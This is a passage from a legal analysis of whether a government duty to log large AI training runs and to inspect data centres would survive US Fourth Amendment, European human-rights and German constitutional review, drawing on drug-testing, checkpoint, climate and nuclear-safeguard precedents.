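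If the police could consult the log freely, the duty would probably fail even with strong test evidence, because that evidence concerns models, while the 2024 judgment requires a connection between the people in the database and possible crimes. The police also could not justify watching a researcher on the basis of an entry alone, because a large training run is lawful and fairly ordinary, and does not indicate whether he is planning an attack.

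## Searches without suspicion in US law

American law starts from a stricter rule than German police law but allows exceptions, some of which require no facts about any particular person. The rule comes from the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a case about mobile phone records, the Supreme Court restated that officers in a criminal investigation normally need a warrant from a neutral magistrate. The magistrate must find a "fair probability" that the search will turn up evidence of a crime, and the warrant must describe the search precisely.

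The example logging duty could not satisfy this rule, because it covers every customer who trains a large model, and training one is not a crime. Its defenders would have to show that collecting the log is not a search, or that it falls under one of the two relevant exceptions, which cover "special needs" and administrative inspections.

### How real the hazard must be

A special need is a purpose beyond ordinary law enforcement that requiring a warrant would frustrate, such as preventing people from driving trains while drunk. Once a court finds such a need, it weighs the government's interest and the likely effectiveness of the search against the loss of privacy. Judges use no formula for this and have disagreed about how much evidence of the hazard the government must have.

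In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the government had ample evidence of past accidents. Regulators had counted at least 21 serious train accidents between 1972 and 1983 in which alcohol or drugs probably played a part. Those accidents killed 25 people. The Supreme Court upheld blood and urine tests for crews after major accidents, even without suspicion of any individual. It reasoned that an impaired employee can cause great loss of life before anyone notices that something is wrong.

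In *National Treasury Employees Union v. Von Raab* (1989), the US Supreme Court considered whether the government could require drug tests with almost no record of harm. The US Customs Service required urine tests from staff who wanted jobs that involved intercepting drugs or carrying a gun. Its head believed his staff were largely drug-free, and no more than 5 of 3,600 employees had tested positive. The Court upheld the tests for these jobs by five votes to four. The majority held that the government may act before a problem reaches its own workforce if the possible harm is substantial. It compared the tests with airport screening, where finding few weapons can be a sign of success.

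Justice Antonin Scalia, who had voted for the railway tests, dissented. He complained that the government could not cite "even a single instance in which any of the speculated horribles actually occurred". He also had a point about the airport comparison, since screening would find little whether it worked or there was nothing to find. But the case for airport screening was stronger than the case for the Customs tests, because hijackers had seized many aircraft before screening began.

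In *Chandler v. Miller* (1997), by contrast, the U.S. Supreme Court voted eight to one to strike down a Georgia law that required candidates for high state office to pass a drug test. Georgia conceded that it had no reason to suspect its officials of using drugs. The Court found no sign of a "concrete danger" and nothing to suggest that the hazards Georgia described were more than "hypothetical," the word EU judges used in the Romanian camera case and in *Pfizer*. It added that a demonstrated drug problem would have strengthened Georgia's case but is not always necessary. The test was also poorly designed, because candidates chose the date and a drug user could abstain beforehand.

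Dery, in *Are Politicians More Deserving of Privacy than Schoolchildren*, argues that *Chandler* exposed the absurdity of this kind of balancing. Candidates could take the test at their own doctor's office and see the result first, whereas the Court had already accepted random tests for school athletes. In 2002 the U.S. Supreme Court extended school testing to pupils in other activities, again saying that a demonstrated drug problem is not always necessary, although teachers there had seen pupils who seemed to be on drugs. Dery's comparison is fair if only the intrusion matters, but Georgia lost because it could point to no real hazard, so even a mild search was too much. Supporters of the logging duty therefore cannot rely only on how little the log contains.

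### When the purpose is ordinary policing

A well-documented hazard does not justify a search without suspicion if the main purpose of the search is to catch criminals. In 1998 the police in Indianapolis stopped 1,161 cars at six checkpoints and walked a drug-sniffing dog around them. About 9 percent of the stops led to an arrest, which showed that the problem was real. The Supreme Court still ruled against the checkpoints in *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), holding that "the gravity of the threat alone cannot be dispositive" of which methods the police may use. It added that the Fourth Amendment would almost certainly allow a suitable roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack, or to catch a dangerous criminal likely to flee along a particular route.

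A year later, in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston*, the Court ruled against a public hospital that tested pregnant patients for cocaine and passed positive results to the police. The hospital ultimately wanted to get the women into treatment, but it used the threat of prosecution to do so, and the police had helped design the policy. An AI authority that routinely gave its log to prosecutors would risk the same result.

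### Subway bags and a protest

Two appeal courts reached opposite results on suspicionless searches meant to prevent terrorism. In July 2005, soon after suicide bombers attacked London's transport system, New York police began searching bags at some subway stations. Officers picked riders at fixed intervals, such as every tenth person, searched only containers large enough to hold a bomb, and let anyone who refused leave the station. According to the City of New York, its three counter-terrorism experts testified that the searches would detect and deter attackers even though riders could walk away, partly because nobody could predict where the searches would be.

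The federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states upheld the subway bag-search programme in *MacWade v. Kelly* (2006). The judges accepted that riders had a full right to privacy in their bags. But they held that the government needs only a substantial and real risk to public safety, not a specific or imminent threat. Police had uncovered plots against the city's subway in 1997 and 2004, and terrorists had bombed trains in Madrid, Moscow and London.

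The city of Columbus, Georgia, made everyone attending a protest walk through a metal detector. About 15,000 people met each November outside a nearby army base to demonstrate against a military school, and in more than a decade nobody had found a weapon there. The city pointed to the national terrorism alert level and asked the court, in a passage that The Volokh Conspiracy quotes, for an opinion allowing such searches at large gatherings "without question". The appeals court for Georgia and its neighbours refused in *Bourgeois v. Peters* (2004). The judges said that the threat of terrorism is everywhere, so it cannot by itself justify searching a large crowd. The city needed some reason to believe that terrorists would target or infiltrate this protest. The searches also burdened free speech, so the comparison with the subway is less exact.

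These rulings are partly consistent. They allow the government to search a place before harm has occurred there if the harm would be grave, the intrusion is limited and some evidence suggests that the danger could reach that place. New York had evidence of plots against its own trains, but Columbus had only a national alert.

The rulings conflict over how close that connection must be. Later in 2006, the New York court upheld searches of passengers and their cars on the Lake Champlain ferries (Punch and Jurists, *Cassidy v. Chertoff*, 2006). The Coast Guard had found that large passenger vessels as a class faced a heightened risk, and the judges deferred to that finding without requiring a threat to these ferries. An AI authority would prefer this approach, because a compute threshold also picks out a class by size. Customers would prefer the Columbus ruling and demand a reason to think the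 danger lies among them.

A post on TeachPrivacy, a privacy law blog, makes a broader objection to *MacWade*. If a court weighs privacy against the threat of a bomb on a crowded train, hardly any privacy interest can prevail, so the balancing would justify nearly any search. The problem would be worse for AI, where the government could cite millions of possible deaths. Protection comes mainly from the requirement that the government show a purpose other than ordinary policing and a real hazard before the balancing starts.

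None of these cases establishes how a judge should treat a catastrophe that has never happened anywhere. Even in *Von Raab*, traffickers were known to bribe and attack customs officers. *Chandler* concerned embarrassment and poor judgement in public office, not mass death. A government could therefore argue that *Chandler*'s requirement of a concrete danger is less strict when the stakes are higher.

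### Administrative inspections

Governments can also look for hazards without suspecting anyone by sending inspectors. Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases* explains that the Supreme Court once required only that these inspections be reasonable, and did not require a warrant. That changed in 1967 with *Camara v. Municipal Court*, about a San Francisco tenant who refused to let housing inspectors in. The Court held that inspectors need a warrant if the occupant objects, but it made the warrant much easier to get. A magistrate can issue one if the inspectors are following reasonable standards, based for example on a building's age, the area's condition or the time since the last inspection. Inspectors don't need evidence of a fault in that particular building, because faults such as bad wiring are often invisible from the street. A companion case applied the warrant rule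 to business premises.

Inspectors do not need this kind of warrant in a "closely regulated" industry, whose owners enter the business knowing that officials will visit. *New York v. Burger* (1987), about a Brooklyn junkyard that took cars apart, set three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, surprise visits must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the statute must substitute for a warrant by giving owners notice of what to expect and limiting inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

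*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) narrowed this exception. Los Angeles required hotels to keep a guest register and show it to any police officer on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the owner must first have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand. The majority noted that the Court had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running a car junkyard. It excluded hotels because nothing inherent in running one poses "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". The owners had not challenged the duty to keep the register.

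Lower courts have been more generous to regulators. Maine requires all lobster boats in the state to carry an electronic tracker that reports their position whenever they are in the water. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Thompson v. Wilson* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the rule in November 2025 as a reasonable inspection of a closely regulated industry. Both sides had conceded that the tracking was a search and that lobster fishing was closely regulated, according to Casemine. One of the fishermen asked the Supreme Court in March 2026 to take the case, and Maine's lawyers opposed the request in *Brief in Opposition* (Frey, Wright and Dafoe, 2026).

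Although nobody was worried about a catastrophe, the lobster ruling upheld a continuous, suspicionless record of where people work because the state had long regulated their trade. In this line of cases, a history of regulation can help justify a search, as evidence of danger does in the special-needs cases.

Inspectors must still be looking for regulatory problems, not crimes. In May 2025 a federal judge in Texas refused immigration officers an inspection warrant to search a business for unauthorised workers. Arnold & Porter's *People Are Not Documents* (2025) reports that the judge considered the search "inherently criminal", partly because the owners might face criminal penalties. An AI law that made unreported training a crime could face the same objection if officials used inspections to build prosecutions.

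### Whether the log is a search

These exceptions may not matter for the logging duty, because under the third-party doctrine people have no protected privacy in information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine to bank records in 1976 and to dialled phone numbers in 1979.

*Chatrie* has narrowed the doctrine. Police investigating a robbery in Virginia used a warrant to get Google's data on every phone near the scene, and identified a suspect from it. Five justices held that collecting even two hours of location data is a search, because such data reveal much about a person's private life and people do not really choose to share them when they use ordinary phone services. A sixth, Justice Neil Gorsuch, agreed with the result but would ask instead whether the records are the customer's own "papers" or "effects".

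The majority still distinguished location data from phone numbers and bank records. A customer's name, a date and an amount of compute look more like bank records than location data. Before *Chatrie*, Lu (2025) similarly concluded in *Compute Monitoring* that the Fourth Amendment probably does not cover figures on compute use, which cloud companies already keep for business reasons, but probably does cover the encrypted data that customers store with those companies. *Chatrie* strengthens her argument on stored data, since the justices compared location records with emails and documents that users regard as their own even on a company's servers.

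Lu also warns that a provider can become an agent of the government if the law makes it search its customers' data in ways it otherwise would not. A duty to report quantities the provider already knows should avoid this, but a duty to inspect customers' code for signs of a large run split among several accounts might not.

Cloud providers have their own Fourth Amendment claim, because the log consists of their business records. The closest precedent is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), in which the Supreme Court upheld a duty on banks to report large cash transactions, even without suspicion of the customer. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Court allowed regulators to demand reports from companies even out of "official curiosity", as long as the demand is within the regulators' authority, not too vague and reasonably relevant.

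But in 2019 a federal judge in New York provisionally blocked a city law that made home-rental platforms such as Airbnb hand over data about their hosts every month. He thought it unreasonable to demand an entire industry's customer records this way. *Curing Administrative Search Decay* (Hans, 2018) had warned that regulators were collecting ever more personal data from such companies under the guise of oversight. The logging duty requires less data about fewer customers, most of them companies. It would be safer still if the statute let a provider contest a demand before a judge without penalty, as *Patel* requires for hotel registers. Congress would have to add that protection itself. *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) points out that the White House's framework contains no Fourth Amendment limit on the data that officials may demand.

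### The log and data centre inspections at each level of evidence

The table gives the probable results, assuming Congress has passed a statute and the police have no routine access to what the authority learns.

| Measure | Warning evidence only | Test evidence added | Incident evidence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log, treated as a routine business report | Probably stands | Stands | Stands |
| Log, treated as a search of customers | Probably fails | Probably stands | Stands |
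| Data centre inspection with an inspection warrant | Arguable | Probably stands | Stands |
| Surprise inspection without a warrant | Fails | Doubtful | Arguable if the industry is closely regulated |

If the log is treated as a routine report, warning evidence could probably justify it, because courts in the business-records cases require a demand to be relevant and manageable but don't require proof of danger. In the EU, by contrast, the CJEU treats a general record of communications as a serious intrusion as soon as companies store it. An American court may never ask the government to justify the log's burden on customers.

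If a court did treat the log as a search of customers, it would turn to the special-needs cases. Surveys and scenarios would then probably not be enough evidence, because the authority, much like Georgia in *Chandler*, could describe a hazard but not show that it was real. The government's best reply would be to cite *Von Raab*, but the danger in that case already existed outside the Customs Service.

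The authority's case would be much stronger if independent evaluators showed in controlled tests that models above a certain size can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The hazard would no longer be merely hypothetical, and the authority could argue, as the Coast Guard did with ferries, that the danger belongs to a class defined by size. The log's light intrusion would then count in its favour. The authority would have most trouble showing that the log is effective. New York's experts relied on the searches being unpredictable, but a developer knows exactly where a compute threshold lies and can stay just below it, much as a Georgia candidate could stop taking drugs before the test. An actual incident in which a model helped a novice make a pathogen would settle whether the hazard is real.

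Data centre inspections intrude more, but *Camara* gives the authority a workable way to conduct them. Congress would have to set safety or reporting rules for the inspectors to check, and the authority would need a neutral plan, such as visiting every site above a certain capacity once a year. A magistrate would not require evidence against a particular site. A company could still argue that the authority needs warning evidence of a real hazard, because fires and disease were familiar dangers when the Court decided *Camara* and the justices relaxed only the need to suspect a particular building. Test results would largely answer that objection.

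Surprise visits without a warrant are much harder to defend, because neither AI development nor cloud computing has the long history of close regulation that mining or gun dealing has. A new industry can still qualify as closely regulated. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mine inspections, the Supreme Court rejected a standard based only on how long an industry had been regulated, because it would have exempted new industries with enormous safety problems, such as nuclear power. Test evidence could help to show the "clear and significant risk" that was missing in *Patel*. But the industry would not count as closely regulated until Congress regulated it in detail, as it has done for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. The authority would also have to explain why a scheduled visit would not be enough. It could argue that a developer can delete files or move a model within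 minutes, which is a stronger reason for surprise than exists in most industries.

A lawful inspection of a data centre would not automatically let officials read what customers store there. After *Chatrie*, a court may well treat a customer's training data and models like the contents of a locked office in someone else's building, which a warrant to inspect the building does not cover. The cloud provider cannot read some of this material either, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell services that, as Lu describes, hide data even from their own staff. Inspectors could check the chips, the power use and the provider's records, but to examine a model they would usually need the developer's consent, a warrant directed at the developer or a separate special need. However, *Chatrie* does not change the rule that officers may search without a warrant when the need is urgent enough, and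 an AI system that was attacking hospitals from a known data centre would very likely qualify.

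## The state's duty to protect life

The Fourth Amendment limits what American officials may do but never requires them to search anyone. A state can also violate European human rights law by doing too little. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life, and the European Court of Human Rights reads it as requiring governments to take reasonable steps against deadly threats from other people, industry and nature. Lawyers call these duties positive obligations. If one of them covers dangerous AI, supporters of the example logging duty could argue that the state is required, not just permitted, to monitor AI development.

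### Warnings of an attack

The leading case began with a teacher at a London school, Paul Paget-Lewis, who became obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman. The school told the police about its concerns in spring 1987. Over the following months someone repeatedly vandalised the Osmans' home and property, and Paget-Lewis reportedly hinted that he was about to do something terrible. In March 1988 he shot and wounded Ahmet and killed Ahmet's father.

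In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the Strasbourg court held that a state breaches Article 2 if its authorities knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk to the life of an identified individual or individuals" and failed to take steps within their powers that might reasonably have averted it. The court rejected the British government's argument that only gross negligence could breach the duty, but said the duty must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the police, who also have to respect suspects' rights. The family lost because a psychiatrist had examined Paget-Lewis three times without finding him mentally ill, and no evidence linked him to the vandalism.

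English judges have treated this as a demanding test. Deka Chambers' *Failure to remove claims* (2022) quotes one who understood it to mean "a very high degree of risk". The phrase "ought to have known" leaves more room for argument. *Fault, knowledge and risk within the framework of positive obligations* argues that it involves a normative judgement, linked to how much one can reasonably ask of the state and whether its inaction caused the harm. An authority that keeps no record of AI training will know less about who is building which systems, and a judge would have to decide whether it should have tried to find out.

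The Beslan siege case extended the test to people nobody could identify in advance. In September 2004 terrorists seized a school in southern Russia. More than 330 people died, over 180 of them children, according to Scottish Legal News' *Russians suffered article 2 violations over Beslan failings, rules Strasbourg*. Strasbourg Observers (2017), a blog about the court, describes internal orders showing that officials knew beforehand that terrorists planned to take many civilians hostage at a school near a particular regional border on 1 September, when Russian schools celebrate the new school year. Russia had also suffered three comparable attacks in the previous ten years.

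In *Tagayeva and Others v. Russia* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found a breach of Article 2. It held that the authorities' information showed a real and immediate risk to a "potential target population". Yet according to Strasbourg Observers, more than 30 armed attackers had gathered and travelled over 35 kilometres without meeting any security, and only one police officer was at the school.

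An AI authority will rarely have information this specific. General warnings about AI do not identify a target or a date, and an evaluation of a model's abilities does not show whom anyone plans to attack. Intelligence that a known group was using a model to prepare an attack on a city's water supply might well meet the legal test. But the state would then have to stop the group, and a list of training runs would do little to help.

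### Dangerous activities

The court has developed a separate duty for inherently dangerous activities, which suits AI better. In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish dump in Istanbul and buried nearby slum houses, killing 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities of such an explosion two years earlier. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the court held that a state must have rules on the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities, and must tell the public about the risks. It applied similar principles to a natural hazard in *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), where officials had not repaired a town's mudslide defences after damage the year before and had not warned residents of the danger of new mudslides.

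This duty applies even without an identified attacker or victim, but the authorities must be able to recognise the hazard. In both cases they had received specific warnings about a specific place. Residents near a Swiss nuclear plant lost in *Balmer-Schafroth v. Switzerland* (1997), where they complained that they could not challenge the plant's new operating licence in court. The judges held that they had not shown that they personally faced a specific and imminent danger. The complaint concerned access to a court rather than Article 2, but it resembles an AI claim more closely than the dump case does, because everyone agreed that a reactor accident would be terrible and the dispute was about whether one was at all likely.

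### Climate change and the Land of Fires

In two recent judgments, the court has moved towards risks spread over a whole population. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (European Court of Human Rights, 2024), four women and an association of older women complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. The court ruled by sixteen votes to one that the right to private and family life includes a right to effective state protection from serious harm caused by climate change. International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)* notes that Switzerland had missed its own targets for cutting emissions, and that the court did not rule on Article 2.

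The judgment is of limited help to a claimant in an AI case. The judges could rely on a broad scientific consensus about the danger of climate change, and they could measure Switzerland's conduct against commitments in international agreements. There is no comparable consensus about AI catastrophe, and no state has promised to reduce its probability by a stated amount.

Such a claim would also be difficult to bring before the European Court of Human Rights. The court rejected the four women's own complaints because they did not meet an especially high threshold for individual victims, and allowed only the association to proceed. The Convention does not let people sue simply on behalf of the public, and the court described its function as "reactive rather than proactive" in a passage of the judgment that ELAW reproduces. Someone who fears that AI will kill everybody has the same problem as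 the four women, because the danger to her is no greater than the danger to anyone else.

The second judgment, *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), deals directly with uncertain science. For decades, criminal groups and businesses dumped, buried and burned hazardous waste in the Terra dei Fuochi (Land of Fires), a part of Campania with about 2.9 million residents (Sommardal, *A Landmark Judgment*, 2025). The authorities knew of the dumping by the early 1990s, and a parliamentary commission reported rising cancer rates in 1996. The government began to map the contaminated land systematically only after a decree of December 2013.

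Italy argued that nobody had proved a causal link between the waste and any particular applicant's illness. The court answered that the applicants did not need such proof. The risk to them was "real and imminent" because they had lived for years in municipalities that the state itself had identified as polluted. Citing a precautionary approach, the judges held that doubt about the exact effects on each person did not remove the duty to protect, because a central part of that duty is to investigate the risk. If doubt removed the duty, a state could escape it by not investigating.

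According to *The Case of Cannavacciuolo et al. (ECtHR)* (2025), this was the first time the European Court of Human Rights had accepted that such widespread and complex pollution posed a real and imminent risk to life. Heri (2025) describes the judgment as taking a risk-based approach to causation. The court told Italy to draw up a comprehensive strategy and set up an independent monitoring mechanism and a public information platform (court notice, *Judgment concerning Italy*, 2025).

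This reasoning is the best support in Strasbourg case law for a duty to monitor AI. It addresses the problem seen with mad cow disease, when the British government cited a lack of evidence although nobody was looking for any. But the uncertainty in Italy was narrower than the uncertainty about AI. The waste contained known carcinogens, and the Italian government did not dispute that exposure to them endangers life. The remaining uncertainty was about who had fallen ill because of it. Experts still disagree about whether some of the feared harms from AI are possible.

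### Germany's minimum and the American refusal

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court derives a similar duty from the right to life in the country's constitution, the Basic Law. Since an abortion judgment in 1993, it has said that the legislature must not fall below a minimum level of protection. The court usually finds a breach only if the state has taken no protective measures, or if its measures are plainly unsuitable, wholly inadequate or far short of what protection requires. In 2021 it accepted that the duty covers climate change but found no breach. Later that year it found a breach of a related duty, because parliament had made no rules to protect disabled people if hospitals ran out of intensive care beds in the pandemic.

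A state will therefore usually win if it has done something about a danger, but may lose if it has done nothing. In its order on the particle collider, the German court applied the same duty but also required the claimant to explain how the disaster could happen.

The US Constitution imposes no general duty on the state to protect life. *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) concerned a small boy in Wisconsin. Social workers had received repeated reports that his father was beating him and had recorded suspicious injuries, but left him at home. When he was four, his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the guarantee of due process limits the state's own actions and does not require it to protect people from each other. The exceptions mainly cover people in state custody. Nobody could use this guarantee to make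 the federal government monitor AI developers, although Congress could require monitoring by statute.

### A right on both sides

In Europe, the duty to protect changes the proportionality test because courts weigh the customers' rights against other people's right to life, not just a policy aim. In Alexy's formula, this supports giving the authority's side a high abstract weight, but it does not make the authority's factual premises more reliable.

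The state can also choose how to fulfil its duty. When terrorists kidnapped the German employers' leader Hanns Martin Schleyer in 1977, his family asked the Federal Constitutional Court to order the government to meet the kidnappers' demands and free their imprisoned comrades. The court refused, reasoning that a state bound to one response would become predictable to terrorists. The kidnappers then killed Schleyer. For AI, a government might choose testing, licensing, inspections or a log. This freedom weakens any claim that it must adopt the log. It also makes the log harder to defend at the necessity step, because a milder measure might fulfil the duty equally well.

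The duty also does not justify a measure that would otherwise violate rights. In 2006 the German court struck down a power to shoot down hijacked passenger planes, holding that the state may protect life only by constitutional means. The CJEU similarly held in 2020 that even positive obligations could not justify storing nearly everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime. Parliament must therefore provide at least the minimum level of protection without placing a disproportionate burden on others. The constitution would probably neither require nor forbid most versions of the logging duty.

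### The claim that states must oversee AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They treat precaution as a general principle of international law and read it into the right to life. They cite General Comment 36, in which the UN Human Rights Committee says that states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life, whether or not those threats result in deaths. In their view, states must assess the danger and create a legal framework for licensing and supervising AI development, including development by private companies. They leave open what form the regulation should take.

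The argument depends on extending environmental law. General Comment 36 endorses precaution in the context of environmental damage, climate change and unsustainable development. It is an influential but non-binding interpretation of a treaty. Druzin and colleagues also cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, in which the committee considered a threat from rising seas that was 10 to 15 years away. But the committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act.

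The more modest reading they also discuss, under which precaution permits regulation without requiring it, is easier to defend. It could help a government if foreign cloud providers challenged the log as a trade barrier. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body has held that a state setting health policy may rely in good faith on a respected minority opinion among scientists.

European officials have applied positive obligations to AI in more general terms. *Positive obligations under the ECHR and the ESC*, part of a Council of Europe handbook, says that states must protect people from abuses by AI companies through due diligence rules, regulation and oversight. It adds that serious risks could significantly narrow the state's freedom to choose how it does this. The handbook dates from April 2026 and concentrates on public administration, according to Ombudsman Malta's *Council of Europe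 publishes manual on human rights and artificial intelligence* (2026). The handbook's example of a possible state failure is not dealing with algorithmic bias, which is a very different harm from an engineered epidemic.

Another part, *The European Convention on Human Rights and The European Social Charter*, cites the Strasbourg court's remark that a state claiming a pioneer role in new technology has a special responsibility to strike the right balance. The remark comes from a 2008 case that the United Kingdom lost because it had kept the DNA of people who had not been convicted. Customers who object to the log could therefore quote the remark as easily as its supporters could.

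In September 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, said that advanced AI could pose an existential risk. *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'* (Katanich, 2026) reports that he called for urgent safeguards and independent checks. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (The Next Web, 2026) adds that he wanted the countries hosting AI development to agree on things the technology must never do. The speech creates no legal duty, but it would make it harder for a government to claim it had not been warned.

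If the only evidence is warnings, the best case for a duty rests on *Cannavacciuolo*. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as nuclear war this century. A state that hears such warnings and investigates nothing somewhat resembles Italy in the 1990s. The case against a duty is that the survey records opinions, whereas the Italian authorities knew of illegal dumps and had cancer figures, and that the court still requires a threat close in place and time. A duty to study the danger, for example by paying for independent tests, seems defensible, but a duty to log every large training run does not.

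The claim would be much stronger if tests showed that a model on sale can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Such a finding would resemble the experts' warning about methane in Istanbul, and a court could reasonably treat developing such models as a dangerous activity. A state with no system for supervising developers would then struggle to defend itself. An EU government could reply that the AI Act already provides for evaluations and for measures against risky models, and that a government may choose that system over a log. Claimants would have to show that the system misses dangerous developers whom a log would reveal.

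The duty also has territorial limits. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, and neither country is a party to the European Convention. On the day of the Swiss climate judgment, the Strasbourg court refused to let young people in Portugal sue 32 other European states over emissions. Druzin and colleagues point instead to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which has held that states are in principle responsible for serious environmental damage abroad caused by activities on their territory. A European government would still have to protect its own residents from a foreign model, but it could do little more than control local access and prepare its defences.

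Evidence from incidents could also trigger the *Osman* duty. If officials knew that an AI system was breaking into one hospital after another, patients in the hospitals likely to be attacked next would be a target population, as in Beslan, and the state would have to use whatever powers it had to warn the hospitals and cut the system off. A government that did not address the cause after the emergency would resemble the Russian officials who did not repair the mudslide defences. Article 2 also requires an effective investigation when people die. A log could help investigators trace the model's origin, which is probably the strongest argument that the duty to protect life calls for this measure. But a government could meet that need by making developers keep their own records and hand them over after an incident.

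## Nuclear safeguards and select-agent rules as precedents

Governments already make some organisations keep records for inspectors without suspecting them of wrongdoing. Nuclear plants must account for their plutonium, and American laboratories must register before they may keep anthrax. These controls are far more intrusive than the example logging duty, so they could support it as precedents if the reasons governments adopted them also apply to chips and training runs.

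### Counting nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and let the agency check that nobody diverts material from peaceful uses. These checks, called safeguards, begin with bookkeeping. Each plant records what it holds, receives and ships, and its government reports the figures to the IAEA. Inspectors check these records by counting fuel assemblies, weighing containers and taking samples.

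From time to time the operator measures the whole stock and calculates the material unaccounted for:

Unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg, it should have 550 kg. If the operator finds only 546 kg, the missing 4 kg may be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly wrong. Such errors grow with the size of the plant. If a plant handles 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within half a percent, its records could be off by 40 kg even if nobody stole anything. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras.

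The IAEA uses the "significant quantity" to decide how much missing nuclear material matters. It defines this as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, gives the current values as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. These figures allow for losses during manufacture, so they differ from the critical mass a bomb needs to explode.

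The agency also aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. These times roughly match how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency assumes the state already has the necessary facilities, has tested the process, and has built and tested every non-nuclear part of the weapon.

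The International Atomic Energy Agency assesses what a country could do with its nuclear material if it tried to build a bomb. It can do this largely from physics and engineering, without estimating the probability that the country wants one.

### Inspections and short-notice access

Routine inspections take place at agreed points in declared plants, and the agreements limit how much time inspectors may spend there each year. If a government's information is inadequate, the agency can request a special inspection elsewhere. It did so in February 1993, after samples suggested North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused, and a month later announced that it would leave the treaty.

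Inspectors had been checking Iraq's declared nuclear material while it ran a secret weapons programme, which they uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. In response, the International Atomic Energy Agency approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, in 1997. Countries that accept it must also report related activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit on 24 hours' notice, or two hours for another building on a site where they are already working.

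Governments can ask for "managed access" to protect trade secrets. A company might cover a piece of equipment or switch off a screen, as long as inspectors can still rule out undeclared nuclear work. The IAEA is not allowed to use these visits to check every declaration mechanically. According to the agency, 136 states had the protocol in force by about 2021, and its funding had not kept pace with demand.

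### From a plague order to a register of people

The American rules on pathogens began with a fraudulent order. In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, bought three vials of plague bacteria from a commercial supplier. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, recounts that Harris used a false letterhead to present his home as a laboratory. The supplier became suspicious when he called to complain about slow delivery, and police found the unopened vials in his car. No law prohibited him from possessing the bacteria, so he pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

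In 1996, Congress ordered health officials to list the most dangerous human pathogens and toxins, now called select agents. Officials had to consider how badly an agent harms people, how easily it spreads, and whether vaccines or treatments exist. From April 1997, laboratories had to register if they shipped or received a listed agent, but not if they only kept one.

In autumn 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to several addresses, infecting 22 people and killing five. The FBI asked for a list of all laboratories holding anthrax, but the register was probably incomplete because it covered only transfers since 1997. Within a year Congress had passed two more laws. They required laboratories to register if they possessed a listed agent, even if they never transferred it, and allowed officials to inspect them. They also barred certain people from access, including fugitives, people convicted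 of serious crimes, and most citizens of countries listed by the government as supporting terrorism.

Everyone who needs access to select agents goes through an FBI records check, even if nobody suspects them. At the end of 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered organisations and 8,902 approved people. The FBI's checks that year identified 18 people whom the law barred from access. Officials carried out 196 inspections and suspended no registrations, but they referred 14 matters to the FBI.

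Investigators concluded that the anthrax in the 2001 letters had probably come from a federal laboratory, and a records check would not necessarily stop a trusted employee. In 2010 President Obama ordered stricter rules for the most dangerous agents. Officials classed 13 of them, including Ebola virus and anthrax, as Tier 1. Laboratories that hold these agents must have three physical barriers and an intrusion alarm, assess staff before and while they have access, and brief them every year on insider threats.

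Pathogens can also be removed from the select-agent list. Officials must review the list at least every two years, and the agriculture department's inspection service (APHIS, 2024) removed five pathogens, effective January 2025.

### What the rules cost research

In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) measured how the two laws affected science. They counted research papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002 and compared the counts with federal funding. As a control they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules do not cover. Morse reports the figures, and the last column is calculated from them.

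| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in funding per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
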